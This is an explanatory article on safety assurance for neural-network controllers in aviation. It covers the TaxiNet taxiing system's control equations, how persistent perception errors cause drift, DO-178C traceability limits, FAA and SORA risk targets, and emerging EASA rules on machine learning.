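# Safety assurance for learned controllers in aircraft taxiing and autonomous aerial navigation

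## Learned controllers in aircraft and drones, and why they are hard to assure

A learned controller is a control system in which at least one part, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers have built such controllers to steer aircraft along taxiways using camera images, to fly small drones and to advise on avoiding collisions in the air. Safety assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and convincing an independent party, normally an aviation regulator, that the evidence is sound. Aviation's established methods for assuring ordinary software depend on engineers being able to explain why each piece of a program is there, which nobody can yet do for the numbers inside a trained network.

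Much of the research uses the example of TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline.

### The control loop

A vehicle's *state* is the few numbers that determine where it goes next. For a taxiing aircraft, these are the cross-track error p (its sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error θ (the angle between its nose and the centreline). The controller has no direct access to either. It receives an *observation*, here a camera image, and computes an *action*, here a steering angle. The action moves the vehicle into a new state, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. The controller and vehicle together form the closed loop.

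*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the control loop using a sensor function h, which produces the observation o = h(s, ξ) from the state s and everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and weather, represented by ξ. The controller computes an action from o, and the laws of motion give the next state. An engineer can write h as a formula for a simple sensor but not for a camera, because the same state can produce an enormous number of different images. Any claim that the loop is safe therefore includes a claim about which images the camera will produce.

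### Where the learning sits

In TaxiNet, a perception network estimates p and θ from the image, and a short handwritten formula uses those estimates to compute the steering command. An investigator can therefore replace the estimates with the true values and see whether a failure disappears. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* with failures they had found in simulation. All of the failures disappeared, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering formula.

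In other designs, a trained policy commands the vehicle directly. A policy is a function that maps the controller's observations to actions. Along with the taxiing example, Akinwande and colleagues study a car whose trained policy sets the brakes 20 times a second, based on the car's speed and an estimated distance to an obstacle. Even if the policy received the true distance, the car could still brake wrongly, because the braking decision is also learned. Trained policies also directly control many self-navigating drones.

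A network can also replace a large decision table that takes up too much memory, as in some aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Engineers can then compare the network's advice with the table's, entry by entry, but they have no comparable table for a network that takes photographs of runways as input.

### Two ways of training

In supervised learning, designers collect example inputs paired with correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers come close to the correct ones. *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and Chinchali, 2021) provides such examples for taxiing, pairing images from a camera on a simulated aircraft's wing with figures such as the distance along the runway and the angle away from the centreline. Labelling these images takes little effort because the simulator already computes the aircraft's true position. Training does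 not establish what the network will do with an image unlike any in the collection.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy with rewards instead of labelled answers. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and each action earns a reward, which is a number given by a formula the designers chose. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the standard formulation, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Because the target is an expected total, a policy can score well and still act dangerously in states it rarely meets.

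### TaxiNet in numbers

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. Boeing's network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Julian and colleagues trained a much smaller network for a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. They cropped and shrank each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and the layer sizes they report imply about 750 weights. Papers call both kinds of network TaxiNet or a similar name, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

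ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, give the equations that most later studies share, and credit them to earlier work by Sydney Katz and co-workers. In steps of length Δt they read:

p_next = p + v · Δt · sin θ

θ_next = θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here v is the taxi speed (5 m/s), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), and φ is the steering angle. In the closed loop, the steering law uses the network's estimates of p and θ because it has no other measurements of them. The benchmark computes a new steering angle once a second and holds it constant in between, while the motion advances in steps of 0.05 s. The aircraft travels 5 m between corrections.

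In the steering law, p is in metres, and θ and φ are in degrees. Akinwande and colleagues list θ in radians, which suits the equations of motion but cannot be right for the steering law. When the aircraft is 5 m from the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the law gives φ = −3.7, which is a gentle turn of the wheel in degrees but more than half a full rotation in radians. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) states its ranges for the same law in metres and degrees. The earlier rudder law of Julian and colleagues, 0.015 times metres plus 0.008 times degrees, weights distance and angle in roughly the same proportion.

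Because v/L equals 1 per second, holding a small steering angle for one second turns the aircraft by about that same angle. Starting 5 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, with perfect estimates, the loop runs like this:

| Time | Cross-track error p | Heading error θ | Steering angle for the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 m | 0.0° | −0.74 × 5.00 = −3.70° |
| 1 s | 4.85 m | −3.7° | −3.59 + 1.63 = −1.96° |
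| 2 s | 4.44 m | −5.7° | −3.29 + 2.49 = −0.80° |
| 3 s | 3.92 m | −6.5° | −2.90 + 2.84 = −0.06° |

The position term steers the aircraft towards the centreline, and the heading term straightens the wheel as the aircraft turns. After ten seconds the aircraft is 0.87 m from the centreline and still moving towards it.

### What an error does in the loop

Suppose the network's estimate of p is always 2 m too high, and the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight. The estimate is 2 m, so the law commands −1.48° and steers the aircraft off the centreline. One second later the true position is −0.06 m, the estimate is 1.94 m and the command is −0.78°. After another second the true position is −0.22 m and the command is −0.32°. The steering law works correctly throughout, but it drives the *estimate* to zero, which leaves the aircraft 2 m from the centreline. In the ninth second the aircraft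 passes 1.5 m, the largest deviation that Boeing's main requirement allows. A constant heading error has a similar effect, and each degree of it shifts the aircraft's final position by 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 m.

If the 2 m error lasts for one second and every later estimate is exact, the aircraft strays by only about 0.23 m before it comes back.

This difference is the main reason why accuracy on single images is such a poor guide to closed-loop behaviour. Suppose two networks are each wrong by 2 m on one image in ten and correct on the rest. The first is wrong on every tenth image, while the second makes all its errors on one 100 m stretch of a 1 km runway where, say, a shadow crosses the paint. Both have an average error of 0.2 m on a test set. By the equations above, the first keeps the aircraft within about 0.3 m of the centreline, and the second takes it almost 2 m off.

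An average also depends on which images went into it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran Boeing's network on 11,108 images and sorted its cross-track estimates into five bands across the taxiway. The network picked the right band for 62% of the images. Its accuracy was 84% for aircraft in the central band, but 25% in the far-left band and 36% in the far-right band, which together supplied only about 9% of the images. When the aircraft was in the far-left band, the network placed it in the central band 38% of the time, the mistake that delays a correction most. The researchers attributed the higher accuracy near the centreline to training data that came mainly from aircraft following it. In the closed loop the errors compound, because drift carries the aircraft towards the positions where the estimates are worst.

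The same group used these per-image figures to estimate the probability of leaving the taxiway. They replaced the camera and network with a table giving the probability of each estimated band for each true band, then combined it with simplified models of the controller and the aircraft. This improves on quoting an accuracy figure, but the model draws each estimate independently, given the aircraft's position, while two images taken a second apart share the same light and shadows. Errors can therefore persist from one image to the next, and the arithmetic above shows that persistent errors are the dangerous ones, so the resulting probability could well be too low.

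Good results in ordinary closed-loop runs do not establish safety either. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations of their small network under four cloud conditions, with the aircraft starting up to 5 m and 20° off the centreline. After 20 seconds, the average distance from the centreline was 0.29 m and the largest was about 1 m. They then searched for small image disturbances that would make the system fail. Changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 26 consecutive images was enough to take the aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline, though each image may look normal on its own.

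Random noise can also make the controller fail, which matters because a runway would not produce a sequence chosen to do harm. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, tests an aircraft that starts 5 m and 10° off the centreline and has 100 m to get within 1 m of it. With exact estimates, the equations above bring it within 0.1 m. The researchers found that with noise on every pixel, it could not meet the 1 m target with 90% likelihood.

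### What the software standard expects

Aviation engineers use "verification" to mean checking a system against its stated requirements, and "validation" to mean checking that those requirements, and the system that meets them, suit the real use. For example, showing that TaxiNet stays within 1.5 m of the centreline in a simulator is verification, while asking whether 1.5 m is the right limit for a given taxiway is validation. Research papers use the words more freely. Akinwande and colleagues use "verification" to mean mathematical proof, and Julian and colleagues call their search for failures "validation".

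Developers normally verify airborne software according to DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA that its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The standard is not law, but *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes it as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that software meets the regulations.

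Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements (what the software must do), refine them into low-level requirements (detailed enough to code from), and then write the source code. They record the links between these in both directions, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. Each requirement also links to the test cases that check its code and to the results of those tests, according to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). An auditor can therefore trace any requirement to the code that fulfils it, and any line of code back to the requirement behind it. Developers must remove code that they can't trace to a requirement, since it might do something that nobody intended.

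TaxiNet's steering law passes this check. A low-level requirement can state the formula and its two constants, a line of code can implement it, and a test can check that inputs of 5 m and 0° produce −3.7°. The perception network can also have a high-level requirement, such as estimating the cross-track error to within some tolerance, but no low-level requirement specifies what any of the weights should be, and no one can trace an individual weight back to a requirement. The code that multiplies pixels by weights is short and traceable, but it would be the same code if the weights were useless. The standard also calls for measuring how much of the code the tests have run, but an auditor learns little from that here, because a single image can run every line.

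*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) also places the break where requirements no longer flow down to explicit lines of code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) identifies the same missing design step but also cites non-deterministic output as a cause, which seems mistaken for a system like TaxiNet. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the same image gives the same estimate every time, so a test repeats exactly. But a passed test on one image supports no firm conclusion about the next image, because no readable design connects the two.

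Much of DO-178C still applies to learned controllers. Developers can plan the work, control versions, trace and test all the conventional code, and test the complete program against its high-level requirements on the actual hardware. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that this is enough at Level D, the grade for software whose failure would have only minor effects, despite what it calls major incompatibilities between the two styles of development. This is plausible because the standard drops most of its demands on low-level requirements and source code at Level D. Those demands apply at higher levels, and it is hard to say how much confidence is lost if they aren't met, because DO-178C doesn't explicitly argue why its steps together produce safe software, as a report for the FAA points out. SAE International's *Artificial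 Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards for such conflicts and outlined what a new one would need. In the meantime, assurance has to rely mostly on the high-level requirements and the tests against them.

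## Setting the safety requirement and the operating limits

Because nobody can trace a network's weights to detailed requirements, a mistake in the high-level requirements carries over into the assurance. Those requirements come from a safety assessment, in which engineers list what could go wrong, grade each outcome by severity, look up how often it is allowed to happen and divide that allowance among the parts of the system. They also write down the operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned component has to work. Any limit on the component's behaviour needs both a rate and a domain.

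### Hazards on the ground and in the air

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants caused by one or more failures. Engineers look for failure conditions in a functional hazard assessment, where they consider what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announces a worked example of such an assessment for a vertical-takeoff aircraft. At the level of the whole aircraft, the list of failure conditions doesn't depend on how a function is built, so a camera-guided taxiing system and a conventional one start with the same list.

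The main hazards in taxiing are leaving the pavement (an excursion), hitting an aircraft, vehicle or person, and entering a runway or other area without permission (an incursion). An excursion at walking pace may only damage the landing gear, but an incursion can be far worse. At Tenerife in 1977, a Boeing 747 on its take-off run hit another that was still taxiing on the runway, and 583 people died.

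A taxiing aircraft can usually make itself safe by stopping. At TaxiNet's speed of 5 m/s, an aircraft braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 4 m. Stopping is not safe on a runway in use, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, because it must keep moving to stay up. A quadrotor can hover, but only while its battery lasts and its controller still works. Losing the steering function may therefore be a nuisance on a taxiway, but losing the equivalent function in the air can be catastrophic.

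The list also has to separate a function that stops from one that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, found that an earlier assessment of an emergency braking system confused the two by treating a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can fail to appear even when every part of the system is on and healthy. Networks tend to fail this way, so an assessment that considers only loss of function will miss many possible failures.

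### Severity, allowed rate and assurance level

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced guidance from 1988, gives the current US figures for large aeroplanes. The last column gives the development assurance level, which determines how rigorously developers must work.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
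| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

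The regulation uses terms such as "extremely improbable", and the numbers are guidance on what those terms mean. Applicants don't have to calculate a rate for minor failure conditions. US guidance for small aeroplanes, such as the Cessna in the TaxiNet studies, sets less strict limits for the worst outcomes.

The figure for catastrophic failures dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA keeps the figure because experience in service has been acceptable, but it warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

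Under a separate rule, a single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated rate. The FAA counts as a single failure any set of failures that the applicant can't show to be independent. If two cameras feed two copies of the same network, one shadow can mislead both, which counts as a single failure. On a plain reading of the rule, a network that could cause a catastrophe by itself needs some other protection, no matter how accurate it is.

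Pai explains that engineers have traditionally set numerical failure targets only for hardware, and that software standards deliberately omit them. Software gets an assurance level instead, and a higher level means more checking during development. Pai expects regulators to require both a level and a failure rate for learned components. According to the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), the applicant proposes the levels and justifies them in the certification plan. The circular refers to SAE's development guidelines, which SAE has since revised as *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023).

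The severity of a failure depends partly on whether a person can correct it. A pilot watching the taxiway can catch a steering error that would put an unattended aircraft on the grass, so removing the pilot can raise the severity class even if the network stays the same. The FAA allows credit for crew action if the crew can recognise the problem and respond without excessive workload. It does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible, so an applicant can't simply assume that pilots catch 99% of mistakes.

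Some failures matter only during taxiing, which takes a few minutes of a flight that may last hours. For these failures, the FAA applies the limit per flight and does not allow the risk to be averaged over the flight's duration. The limit therefore allows about one major taxiing failure in 100,000 flights, whereas averaging over four-hour flights would allow four.

### Drones start from the people below

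A small drone carries no people, so the harm from a crash depends on whom it hits. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is based on this fact. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, develops SORA, and European regulators accept it for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need full certification.

In SORA 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024, the operator first determines a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the population density below. A drone up to 1 m across, flying no faster than 25 m/s, scores 1 over land the operator keeps clear of bystanders and 5 over a suburb with a few thousand people per square kilometre. The operator then assigns an air risk class, from a to d, for the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. Mitigations, such as flying when fewer people are outside, can lower the classes.

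Together the classes give an assurance level from I to VI. In airspace of class b, the suburban flight is at level IV, which corresponds to roughly one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours. The flight over cleared land is at level II, which corresponds to roughly one in 100 hours. The target for the same learned controller is therefore a hundred times stricter over the suburb than over cleared land.

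SORA requires more of the flight controller at higher levels. Levels I and II require no evidence that the design is safe and reliable. At level III the design has to limit the harm from probable failures, and at level IV the designer also needs a way to detect and manage malfunctions. Levels V and VI add failure-rate requirements like those in crewed aviation, along with recognised software development standards. SORA also sets containment requirements to limit the chance that the drone leaves its planned volume and enters neighbouring areas. These can be strict even at a low level if a crowd is nearby. An experimental policy can therefore fly legally with little evidence about its network, but the operation is then safe mostly because few people are below.

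### Making "stay on the taxiway" testable

A tester needs to know which distance to measure, what limit applies, for how long and from which starting positions. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues wrote it in a logic for properties that unfold over time:

□(CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the cross-track error in metres, and □ means "at every moment of the run". Some of their tests started the aircraft up to 8 m off the centreline, where it would break this rule before it had moved. For those they used a weaker version:

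◇[0,10] □(CTE ≤ 1.5)

This requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay that close until the 30-second run ends.

The formula works only if CTE is an unsigned distance. If a programmer supplies the signed position, with left as negative, an aircraft 5 m to the left passes because −5 is less than 1.5. The time limit also needs checking. With the steering law from the first section and perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 8 m out and points straight ahead is still about 1.4 m from the centreline after 10 seconds. That leaves the network almost no room for error, so a failure from such a start may be due more to the steering than to the perception.

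Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, set two properties for a similar system:

- **P1:** the aircraft will not leave the runway.
- **P2:** the controller will guide the aircraft towards the centre of the runway.

P1 needs a numerical limit before it can be tested, and that limit is 10 m because the runway edges are 10 m either side of the centreline. This is much weaker than Boeing's requirement. The aircraft in the first section that settled 2 m off the centreline satisfies P1 indefinitely but breaks the 1.5 m limit. The 10 m limit also does not account for the aircraft's width. For example, if the main wheels are 3.6 m apart, the outer one leaves the pavement when the aircraft's centre is 8.2 m from the centreline.

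P2 cannot yet be tested as a requirement, because "towards the centre" gives neither a distance nor a deadline. Katz and colleagues calculated that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error under 10°, would reach a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. A system will always meet a limit copied from what it already achieves, so using this calculated time as a requirement would need separate evidence that 16 seconds is soon enough for the runway in question.

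The guarantees in both results also cover only runway images that a second network can generate. That network was trained on 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200 m stretch of one runway, so the guarantees fall well short of showing that the aircraft will not leave the runway.

None of these properties includes a rate. "Always" can be the pass criterion for a single run or the target of a proof, but no one can observe every future taxi. If the safety assessment classes an excursion as major, the full requirement is that excursions occur on fewer than about one flight in 100,000 within the stated domain.

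### From a system objective to a network's miss rate

Dividing the system's allowance among its parts is harder for a network than for a pump, because accuracy on images and failures per hour are different kinds of number. Pai works through the conversion for an emergency braking system that also operates during taxiing. A forward camera films the scene, a network looks for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches a prohibited area. (The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.)

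The crew are already looking for the signs, so a missing alert counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety assessment uses a fault tree, a diagram of the fault combinations that produce the failure condition. It gives the sign detector an allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight meets two signs, so the assessment halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls the result a limit per taxi operation, but the halving suggests it is a limit per sign.

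The detector confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least 6 of 12 consecutive images. The aircraft's stopping distance limits the number of images. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². The system must detect the sign from 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. At ten images a second, that is enough time for 12 images.

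The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, at which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten can apparently meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000. The earlier assessment had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and needed only 5 detections out of 12. By the same formula, those settings miss 4 signs in 10,000, which is twice the limit.

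Pai also uses a general statistical bound to derive a test-set size. The test set needs 26,393 independent samples to show with high confidence that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124) of the true rate. Consecutive frames of one video don't count as independent.

One of Pai's other requirements looks less sound. It caps the share of misses in each set of 12 images at 0.187, the average plus one standard deviation, so it allows two misses but not three. A network with exactly the permitted average miss rate and independent errors would exceed the cap on about one set in nine, so the cap can't serve as a limit for every set.

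The main weakness is the assumption that the network's misses are independent from image to image. Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses the sign in the first image will often miss it in the rest. Suppose 1% of signs stand in glare that makes the network miss every image, and it misses 9.1% of images of the other signs. It then misses 10% of images overall, as required, but fails to alert at 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit. If the network detected each sign either in all 12 images or in none, the same 10% miss rate would mean failing to alert at 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

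Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, but argues that the binomial model serves only to write the requirements, and that testers must check them, including the limit on missed signs, using realistic sequences. This is sensible, but it undercuts the claim that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction. Pai correctly reasons that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. That makes consistent failure the worse case, and the aircraft is protected by the limit on missed signs, since the miss rate of 0.1 does not guard against such failure. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and accepts that omitting them makes the current requirements too optimistic.

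### How much one bad image matters

The same problem arises with TaxiNet. Suppose the safety assessment allows 10⁻⁵ steering failures per hour of taxiing and the camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If any single error by the network caused a steering failure, its error rate per image could be at most 10⁻⁵ / 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low to demonstrate with any realistic set of test images.

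One bad image has very little effect, as the first section showed. A 2 m error has to persist into the ninth second, for more than 80 images, before the aircraft passes the 1.5 m limit. If errors were independent from image to image, almost any network would be safe, because even one that was wrong on one image in ten would have a 10⁻⁸⁰ chance of being wrong on 80 given images in a row.

Neither number is useful, because the first counts a harmless flicker as a failure and the second ignores the shadows, worn paint and dirty lenses that can make the network wrong for many images in a row. At 5 m/s, a single misleading shadow about 45 m long is enough to cause a failure. The requirement should limit how often long runs of errors occur, here to one per 100,000 hours of taxiing.

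A requirement on the network should therefore pair the size of an error with its duration. With the steering law from the first section, a steady 5 m error takes the aircraft past 1.5 m in the fourth second, while a steady 1.4 m error can last indefinitely. Engineers can calculate such pairs before training the network, and testers can look for them in recorded sequences.

### Stating the operational design domain

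All of these rates depend on the operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2025) proposes listing these conditions in a table, using a format adapted from the car industry. Each row names an attribute, marks it as included or excluded, and gives its values. For the learned component, the table also gives the expected distribution of the values and, where possible, the sensor that supplies them. The European regulator reserves "operational design domain" for this component-level description and calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain". The car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole system, which can cause confusion.

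The table below puts the conditions that Fremont and colleagues varied into roughly this format. The last column is only a suggestion for how an aircraft might check each condition.

| Attribute (all included) | Values | Distribution in the tests | Possible check on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm, local time | Uniform | Clock |
| Cloud | Six simulator types, clear to stormy | Equal odds in dry runs | Weather report |
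| Rain | None, or 25–100% of the simulator's scale | Dry in two-thirds of runs | Rain sensor |
| Starting distance from centreline | Up to 8 m either side | Uniform | Satellite positioning |
| Starting heading error | Up to 30° either side | Uniform | Inertial sensors |

This definition is far better than "daylight and moderate weather", which is too loose to test. Under that looser wording, one engineer might collect training images at noon while another tests at 6.30 on a winter morning, and both could claim to be inside the domain. The detailed version still has gaps. It gives rain as a percentage, which has no meaning outside the simulator; a real-world rule would need millimetres per hour. The minimum is 25% because the simulator did not seem to draw lighter rain. A range of "0–100%" would have included light rain that no image showed.

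Omissions are harder to spot. In the format of Werner and colleagues, leaving out an attribute means assuming it has no effect, which the developer has to validate later. The table has no row for runway intersections, yet TaxiNet veered off the test runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses it and obscures its markings.

A table that gives a separate range for each attribute also allows every combination of values within those ranges. Heavy rain under a clear sky fits the table but makes no physical sense, so Fremont and colleagues needed an extra rule to exclude it. Combinations that do occur, such as low sun on a wet surface, need deliberate coverage because the separate ranges don't show that they are difficult.

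The distribution column matters because a measured error rate holds only for the mix of conditions in which it was measured. The tests spread starting positions evenly across 16 m, whereas an aircraft in service spends most of its time near the centreline. A developer could also choose a mix that hides a weakness, for instance by averaging poor results at dawn with good ones at noon. The FAA limits a similar practice in ordinary safety analysis. Applicants should usually assume that the aircraft will meet any discrete condition it is designed for, such as flight in cloud. They may give a condition a lower probability if the figure is on the FAA's list, or if they can support it with statistically valid data or service experience. If the same principle applies to learned components, a network whose domain includes dawn should meet its required error rate at dawn, unless the developer can justify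 a lower probability of taxiing then.

The developer can instead exclude dawn from the operating conditions, which is often the easiest way to meet a requirement. Werner and colleagues treat an exclusion as a condition in which nobody may operate the system, or in which it must switch off. A clock can enforce an exclusion by time of day, but excluding "confusing shadows" would require the aircraft to recognise them, which may be as hard as detecting the centreline through them.

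## What regulators and standards ask for

A developer who has a safety requirement and an operational design domain still has to agree with a regulator on what evidence will be acceptable. As of late 2026, neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a binding rule specific to machine learning in aircraft. EASA has proposed detailed specifications and published long guidance papers, while the FAA has mostly set out principles. Both expect to rely on an industry standard that is still a draft.

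### What binds an applicant today

A camera-guided taxiing system has to meet the same general safety rules as a conventional one. Developers can use DO-178C for the ordinary software around the network, but they lack an agreed means of compliance for the network itself, meaning a method the regulator accepts for showing that the network meets the rules.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends Europe's basic aviation law so that later aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* link EASA's planned objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight.

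Guidance can still become binding on a single project. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA says it may apply the material to a certification project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant must deal with a particular problem. EASA had already applied its concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The FAA can also impose special conditions where its existing rules don't fit a new design.

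### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in the second of which an algorithm finds patterns in unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning is not in the scope the outlet describes.

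*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that the consultation was due to last three months, but it closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

The first NPA is generic. EASA planned a second one for 2026 to fit the framework into the rules for each part of aviation, but Ryan reports that it was also still to come as of September. It has many rules to cover, since the EASA terms of reference for the whole task list regulations on crew licensing, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone traffic services, along with all the related certification specifications. For now, the developer of a taxiing system can see what kind of evidence EASA wants but not which airworthiness requirement it will be needed for.

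The guidance has advanced further than the rules. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. These additions matter most for drones, because a drone that flies itself with a trained policy uses both reinforcement learning and advanced automation, which are outside the scope of Issue 02.

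### How much authority the system has

EASA sorts applications by how the human and the system share decisions. The levels below follow EASA (2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The sublevels follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarizes the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. The examples are not EASA's classifications.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
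|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts taxiing recordings for later study |
| 1A, 1B | A person makes every decision; the system improves what they perceive (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | A detector that alerts the crew to a No Entry sign |
| 2A, 2B | The system can act, but a person oversees it and can override it; at 2B they share a goal and work as a team | Camera-guided steering with a pilot watching |
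| 3A | The system has full authority, and a remote person steps in when alerted | A delivery drone with a supervisor on call |
| 3B | The system has full authority and no person is involved | A drone that completes its mission alone |

These levels are separate from the development assurance levels, A to E, which depend on the severity of a failure. A Level 1 system whose wrong alert could lead the crew into serious danger can have a higher assurance level than a Level 3 drone flying over empty land.

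A system's level can also change while its network stays the same. TaxiNet with a pilot watching would probably be at Level 2, and removing the pilot would move it to Level 3. The applicant would then have to replace everything the pilot contributed to the safety argument.

The pilot's contribution may be smaller than it appears. EASA tells authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the taxiing equations support this. If the network's estimate jumps to 5 m too high and stays there, the aircraft passes the 1.5 m limit in the fourth second. A pilot who needs three seconds to react, as Pai assumed for braking, has less than a second to notice the problem. With a 2 m error, the pilot has five or six seconds, but the drift is slower and harder to see. An applicant who claims Level 2 should therefore have to show that pilots catch such errors in time, perhaps in simulator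 trials.

At Level 3A, the remote supervisor relies on an alert. An alert based on the network's estimate would miss a constant error in that estimate, because the steering law drives the estimate to zero even as the aircraft drifts off the centreline. The alert therefore needs another source of information, such as satellite positioning. Proposed Issue 03 also allows "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over monitoring, and that system needs a separate source of information for the same reason.

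### Learning assurance for a taxiing network

The weights of a learned model cannot be traced individually to requirements, so EASA asks for learning assurance, in which the applicant shows that the data, the training and the trained model are fit for the intended function. Conventional development is usually drawn as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, in which the first V covers producing and checking the trained model, and the second covers putting it on the aircraft's hardware and checking it again.

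For TaxiNet, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. **Requirements and domain.** The developer allocates requirements to the network, such as limits on the size and duration of its errors, and defines its operational design domain. Werner and colleagues derive this domain from a concept of operations, the operating conditions of the whole system and a breakdown of its functions, using collision avoidance as their example.
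2. **Data.** The developer collects and labels images, shows that they represent the domain, and keeps separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. **Training.** The developer chooses the network and training method, records the settings and trains the model.
4. **Checking the trained model.** The developer measures performance on images that played no part in training, including how the estimates respond to small changes in the image.
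5. **Implementation.** The developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. **Checking the implemented model.** The developer repeats the tests on that computer, confirms that the earlier data and training work was sound, and tests the result against the original requirements.

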